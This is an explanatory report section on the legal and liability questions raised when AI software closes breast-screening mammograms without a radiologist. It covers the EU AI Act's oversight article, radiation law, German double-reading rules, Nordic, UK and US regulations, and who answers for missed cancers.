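Cancer registries can show which women were diagnosed after AI closed their exams, including women treated outside the screening programme. Local records alone may not be enough. In the British study of Google's software, local databases could be missing interval cancers, so the researchers had to add cases to match each service's official rate.

Linkage gives the number of cancers but does not show how many were missed by mistake. To judge which women they would have recalled, radiologists would need to review the earlier mammograms without knowing the outcomes, mixed with mammograms from healthy women. The programme should also follow women to their next screen, since some cancers in the closed exams will not cause symptoms before then.

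If a programme with two-yearly screening started closing exams in January 2027, its count of interval cancers from the first year would not be complete until the end of 2029, even without registry delays. By then, a site with 20,000 exams a year would have closed more than 34,000 exams.

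## Laws, programme rules and liability

Vara's certificate lets the company sell software that closes exams without a radiologist, but it does not permit any screening programme to leave exams unread. National rules determine whether a programme may do so, and The Next Web reports that some of Vara's customers work under guidelines that bar the practice. Radiation law determines who is responsible for each X-ray, screening rules set how many people read it, and the EU's AI Act will govern how people supervise the software. A programme has to comply with all of these rules.

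### What human oversight means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in medical devices such as Vara's as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override its output "in any particular situation" and stop the system. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

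The article does not expressly require a person to check every result. It does require this for one other use, remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore knew how to require a human check of each output, but did not do so for medical devices.

The power to override a result is of little use if nobody looks at the exam. A programme could let radiologists reopen closed exams, for instance when a woman reports a lump, but that would help only women who already had a reason for concern. Staff must also be able to notice malfunctions, and a single site might need years to notice that missed cancers had doubled. Article 14 probably permits letting AI close exams, but only with much better monitoring than one site can do alone.

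Vara presents ATMON as the oversight that the EU AI Act requires. ATMON's automatic return to full reading resembles the stop function in Article 14, but the article is about people being able to intervene, and Vara runs ATMON itself. A screening programme would still need its own staff who understand the system and have the authority to switch it off.

None of this is binding yet. The EU has deferred the duty for medical devices to 2 August 2028, as The Next Web reported and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. That date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among them. The delay also covers Article 13, which will require suppliers to tell radiology departments how well a product performs and what its limitations are, as EMJ's *Ethical AI in Radiology* (2026) explains.

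Even in 2028, the duty may not apply to products already on the market, because the amended Act covers them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Vara updated its software ten times during PRAIM, so coverage will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline is more likely to affect a Nordic region that runs its own screening than a German screening unit, which doctors run under contract.

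The duty could also narrow, because the European Commission may limit parts of the AI Act for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

### Who answers for an X-ray

Radiation law is already in force and deals more directly with reading. *Chapter VII Medical Exposures* of the EU's radiation directive requires every medical exposure to take place "under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner", meaning a doctor, dentist or other qualified health professional. This responsibility for individual exposures includes deciding that the exposure is justified, trying to keep the dose low, and making the "clinical evaluation of the outcome" (European Union, 2014), which for a screening mammogram is the reading.

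Software therefore can't hold the responsibility. It is less clear whether software can do the evaluation on behalf of a practitioner who does, because the directive does not expressly require the practitioner to look at the images.

A strict reading of the law would rule out letting AI close exams without a radiologist, because responsibility applies to each individual exposure and a doctor who never opens an exam has hardly evaluated its outcome. Supporters of a looser reading could argue that screening programmes already use general rules in place of individual judgement. In Germany, the law treats a screening X-ray as justified if the woman is the right age and enough time has passed since her last mammogram, so no doctor decides this for each woman. A government could similarly provide that a low AI score counts as an evaluation, with a named practitioner responsible for it. It would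 have to write that rule, however, and Germany's current rule for reading mammograms is the opposite.

### Two physicians for every German exam

German law forbids X-ray screening of healthy people for diseases such as cancer unless an ordinance permits it, as the federal radiation protection office (BfS) explains in *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025). BfS lists three texts that govern breast screening: the ordinance, a directive on cancer screening and an annex to the national contract for physicians.

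The German environment ministry's 2018 ordinance, the *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, requires two doctors to read the images independently. Each must have training in radiation protection and read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year. Doctors in their first year of screening may read as few as 3,000, but a third person must then read the same exams. The readers must also consider the woman's previous screening images, which version 1.7 of Transpara could not do.

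The ordinance permits screening X-rays only if the programme meets all of these requirements. On a plain reading, a programme that let AI clear exams without a radiologist would break a rule about reading and also lose its legal basis for taking the X-rays.

The directive, which is also binding, comes from the G-BA, the committee that decides what Germany's statutory health insurance covers. Its *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026) states that screening mammograms are "durch zwei Ärztinnen oder Ärzte unabhängig voneinander befundet", or read by two physicians independently of each other. Neither may know the other's finding, and they must read in different places or at different times. This rules out replacing even one reader with AI, so German programmes can't make full use of Vara's earlier certificate for an independent second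 reader either.

The 2023 version of the annex to the physicians' contract includes sections on the qualifications that readers need. Although it is a contract rather than a statute, it binds the doctors who take part in the programme. KVSH (2023), the association of insurance physicians in Schleswig-Holstein, has put it online.

#### What changed in 2026

The changes made or proposed in 2026 leave double reading in place. An amendment to the G-BA directive took effect in March, and another will let women object to some uses of their data from January 2027. In July, the G-BA was also considering lowering the starting age for screening from 50 to 45 and updating the directive's reference to the contract annex from the July 2024 version to the January 2026 version. It proposed no change to the paragraph on double reading.

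The Bundesumweltministerium's draft amendment to the screening ordinance, the *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, would also lower the minimum age for screening to 45. The ministry expects this to add about 600,000 exams a year to the current 3.5 million. With two readers per exam, that would mean about 1.2 million more readings a year.

The draft would relax the rules on taking mammograms but not on reading them. Medical assistants could take mammograms without a doctor on site if a doctor could intervene remotely at any moment and had constant access to the images and technical data. Each assistant would also need to have examined more than 700 women in the previous year with a doctor nearby. A future rule allowing AI to close exams without a radiologist could likewise set conditions on the threshold, the monitoring and the checking of closed exams.

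The G-BA might be able to make that change alone. Under the ordinance, a programme counts as meeting the requirements if it follows the current version of the G-BA directive. If the G-BA allowed AI to close exams, a programme could therefore argue that it also complied with the ordinance. But a court might not accept that the G-BA can set aside a rule the ministry has kept.

A programme would also have to change what it tells women. A German screening leaflet on the town of Bargteheide's website promises that at least two doctors will independently assess every mammogram.

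### Regional choice in Denmark and Sweden

In Denmark and Sweden, regional authorities run breast screening and have much more freedom over how to read the exams. Denmark's Capital Region moved most exams from two readers to one in 2021. Double reading is the standard of care in the Swedish region of Skåne, according to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, but low-risk exams in the MASAI trial could still have a single reader.

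Single reading is lawful, but this does not prove that screening without a reader would be, because going from one reader to none is a bigger legal step than going from two to one. Double reading in these regions is largely a matter of custom and professional advice, whereas the EU radiation directive binds both countries and requires a responsible practitioner for every exposure.

### The United Kingdom's rules and the EDITH trial

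The UK has kept the EU directive's approach in its Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017. Employers must make sure someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. The regulations divide the duties among employers, referrers, practitioners and operators, and give no such role to software. Unlike the German rules, they don't reserve reading for physicians, and trained radiographers also read screening mammograms. But if software closed an exam without a human reader, it would still be unclear whose evaluation the record contained.

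The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on changes to screening. A 2021 review for the committee by Freeman and colleagues concluded that the evidence on AI fell far short of what a programme would need to adopt it. The committee's advice is not legally binding, but a national programme would be unlikely to let AI clear exams without a radiologist unless the committee supported it.

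The EDITH trial is meant to supply better evidence. The government's plan, announced in February 2025, was to include nearly 700,000 women and test whether one specialist using AI could do the reading that now takes two. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. If one specialist still reads each exam, EDITH will show whether the second reader is necessary but provide little evidence about removing both.

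### An American law about the reader

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and enforces the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. The Act requires qualified physicians to interpret mammograms, and its regulations require each report to name the interpreting physician. Even if the FDA authorised rule-out software for sale, a clinic therefore could not use it under these rules without a physician interpreting the mammograms.

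Current products stay within this limit. Transpara is cleared only as a reading aid, and its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, warns against basing decisions about a patient's care on the software's analysis alone. The FDA has also cleared products that move suspicious mammograms to the front of the reading list, but radiologists still read the rest.

The FDA accepts autonomous diagnosis in other fields. According to The Next Web, in 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes without a clinician interpreting them. No equivalent of the mammography act applies to those photographs. To allow autonomous diagnosis in breast screening, Congress would probably have to change the law, or the FDA would have to find a way to treat a physician as the interpreter of an exam the physician never saw.

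### What professional bodies advise

Professional guidance is more open to AI than the law is, but most of it assumes that a person still reads each exam. In their recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino and colleagues describe AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule. They think it could at least partly replace one of the two readers in screening if programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and cancer detection. For tomosynthesis, they find too little evidence to recommend AI.

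Letting software close exams that no radiologist opens falls outside this advice, because a radiologist can't overrule the software on those exams. But Schiaffino and colleagues were writing in August 2025, before the Córdoba results and MASAI's figures on interval cancers. The society might take a different view now, although in both trials a human read every exam.

The German guideline on breast cancer goes further. DocCheck, a website for doctors, quotes it as saying that AI used as a substitute could reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good. The guideline considers the evidence sufficient to test this soon in the German programme, for example as a replacement for double reading. That could mean one physician plus AI or no physician at all, but the trials DocCheck cites all kept at least one physician. The recommendation is only for a test and does not override the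 G-BA directive. DocCheck notes that two independent readers are still obligatory.

The table separates what the law requires from what experts advise and what programmes do by habit or local choice.

| Place | Law | Guidance | Custom or local choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A practitioner is responsible for each exposure; AI oversight duty from August 2028 | Two readers, as a conditional recommendation; AI as an optional aid | Varies by country |
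| Germany | Two physicians read every exam | Test AI as a substitute for readings | Little room for local choice |
| Denmark and Sweden | EU radiation law | European guidance applies | Regions use one or two readers |
| UK | Someone records an evaluation of each exposure | The screening committee advises on changes | Two readers, with different ways of settling disagreements |
| US | A qualified physician interprets every mammogram | No general endorsement of closing exams | Usually one reader |

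### Who is liable for a visible cancer

AI might clear a woman whom two radiologists would have recalled for a tumour like the 29 mm one in the Australian series. If doctors diagnosed the tumour a year later, she could bring a claim against the manufacturer, the programme or the physician in charge. Courts have had little opportunity to decide such cases because no site is publicly known to be using AI this way.

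In *AI in Radiology*, Contaldo, Pasceri and colleagues reviewed case law and literature on radiologists' use of AI. They conclude that the physician remains primarily responsible for an error, and that developers may share liability under medical device law. This makes sense when a radiologist has read the images, but less so when the AI closes an exam without one, because the physician made no decision about that woman. Any negligence would have to lie in how the physician set up or supervised the system.

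#### The manufacturer

EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely.

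A missed cancer alone would not prove a defect, because almost any useful threshold leaves some cancers below it. The case for a defect would be stronger if the software missed more cancers than the company had led buyers to expect, or if it began to fail after an update. Vara's public announcements include no expected number of missed cancers for outsiders to compare with the results.

Vara sets each site's threshold. A company that sells a reading aid can defend itself by pointing out that a doctor made the final decision. That defence is much weaker when the company controls the threshold and its software issues the result.

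Causation would be the hardest part for many women to prove. In the large Norwegian archive, radiologists had found only about one in seven of the cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of exams. If AI had cleared those exams, the women whose cancers radiologists had not found could not have shown that double reading would have led to an earlier diagnosis. A woman would need experts to review her images, preferably without knowing that she had cancer, and then estimate what difference the delay had made.

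#### The programme and its physician

The programme chooses the product, agrees to the threshold and decides what to tell women. Harvey, a speaker at the congress that EMJ covered, stressed that vendors are not solely responsible. If the law requires a human reader, a programme that closes exams without one breaks it, even if the product has a valid CE certificate. A programme would also be in a weak position if it closed exams with a product certified only as a reading aid, such as Transpara.

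German rules make the physician in charge of each screening unit responsible for organising the readings and giving each woman her final result. If Germany allowed AI to close exams without changing this rule, that physician could face a claim over images that no doctor had seen. The outcome would depend largely on whether the physician had followed the conditions for using the software and acted on warning signs.

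Existing advice on disagreement with AI is of little help here. Contaldo and colleagues argue that physicians who reject the software's finding must be able to justify their choice by professional standards. Schiaffino and colleagues hold that radiologists can overrule it without explaining why in the report. Both groups assume that a physician has looked at the exam and formed an opinion.

### Whether a person should have to sign

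One way to settle responsibility is to require a physician to sign every normal result. The woman would know who was accountable, and the programme could more easily satisfy radiation law. According to Verboom, most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, so requiring a signature would also be closer to what they want.

The value of a signature depends on whether the physician reads the images first. The site in the earlier monitoring example closes 11,400 exams a year. One reader working at the average speed in PRAIM would need about 124 hours a year to read them. Two readers would find about 1.9 cancers in those exams. If a single reader caught the same share as in the older Norwegian simulation, that reader would find about 1.4, or one for every 90 hours of reading. Reading the exams would also cause some of the false recalls that closing them avoids.

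Some programmes would accept that to keep a person involved. But the estimate depends on the reader paying full attention, and the PRAIM figures suggest that a normal tag may make radiologists less alert. A physician who expects to find one cancer in many thousands of exams may start approving them almost automatically.

If the physician signs without looking at the images, the signature takes almost no time but doesn't help detect cancer. It makes it easier to blame the physician for a mistake they had no chance to prevent. It would also mislead women who assume that a doctor's name on a letter means a doctor has seen their mammogram.

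Requiring a signature is therefore worthwhile only if the signer must read the exam, which would mean giving up rule-out. A country that wants AI to close exams would do better to make a named physician responsible for the whole system. That physician would approve the threshold, have radiologists check a sample of closed exams, and stop the software when something looks wrong. This arrangement fits the AI Act's idea of oversight well but fits radiation law less well, because radiation law makes the practitioner responsible for each woman's exposure. Lawmakers would therefore need to state explicitly that supervising the system is enough.
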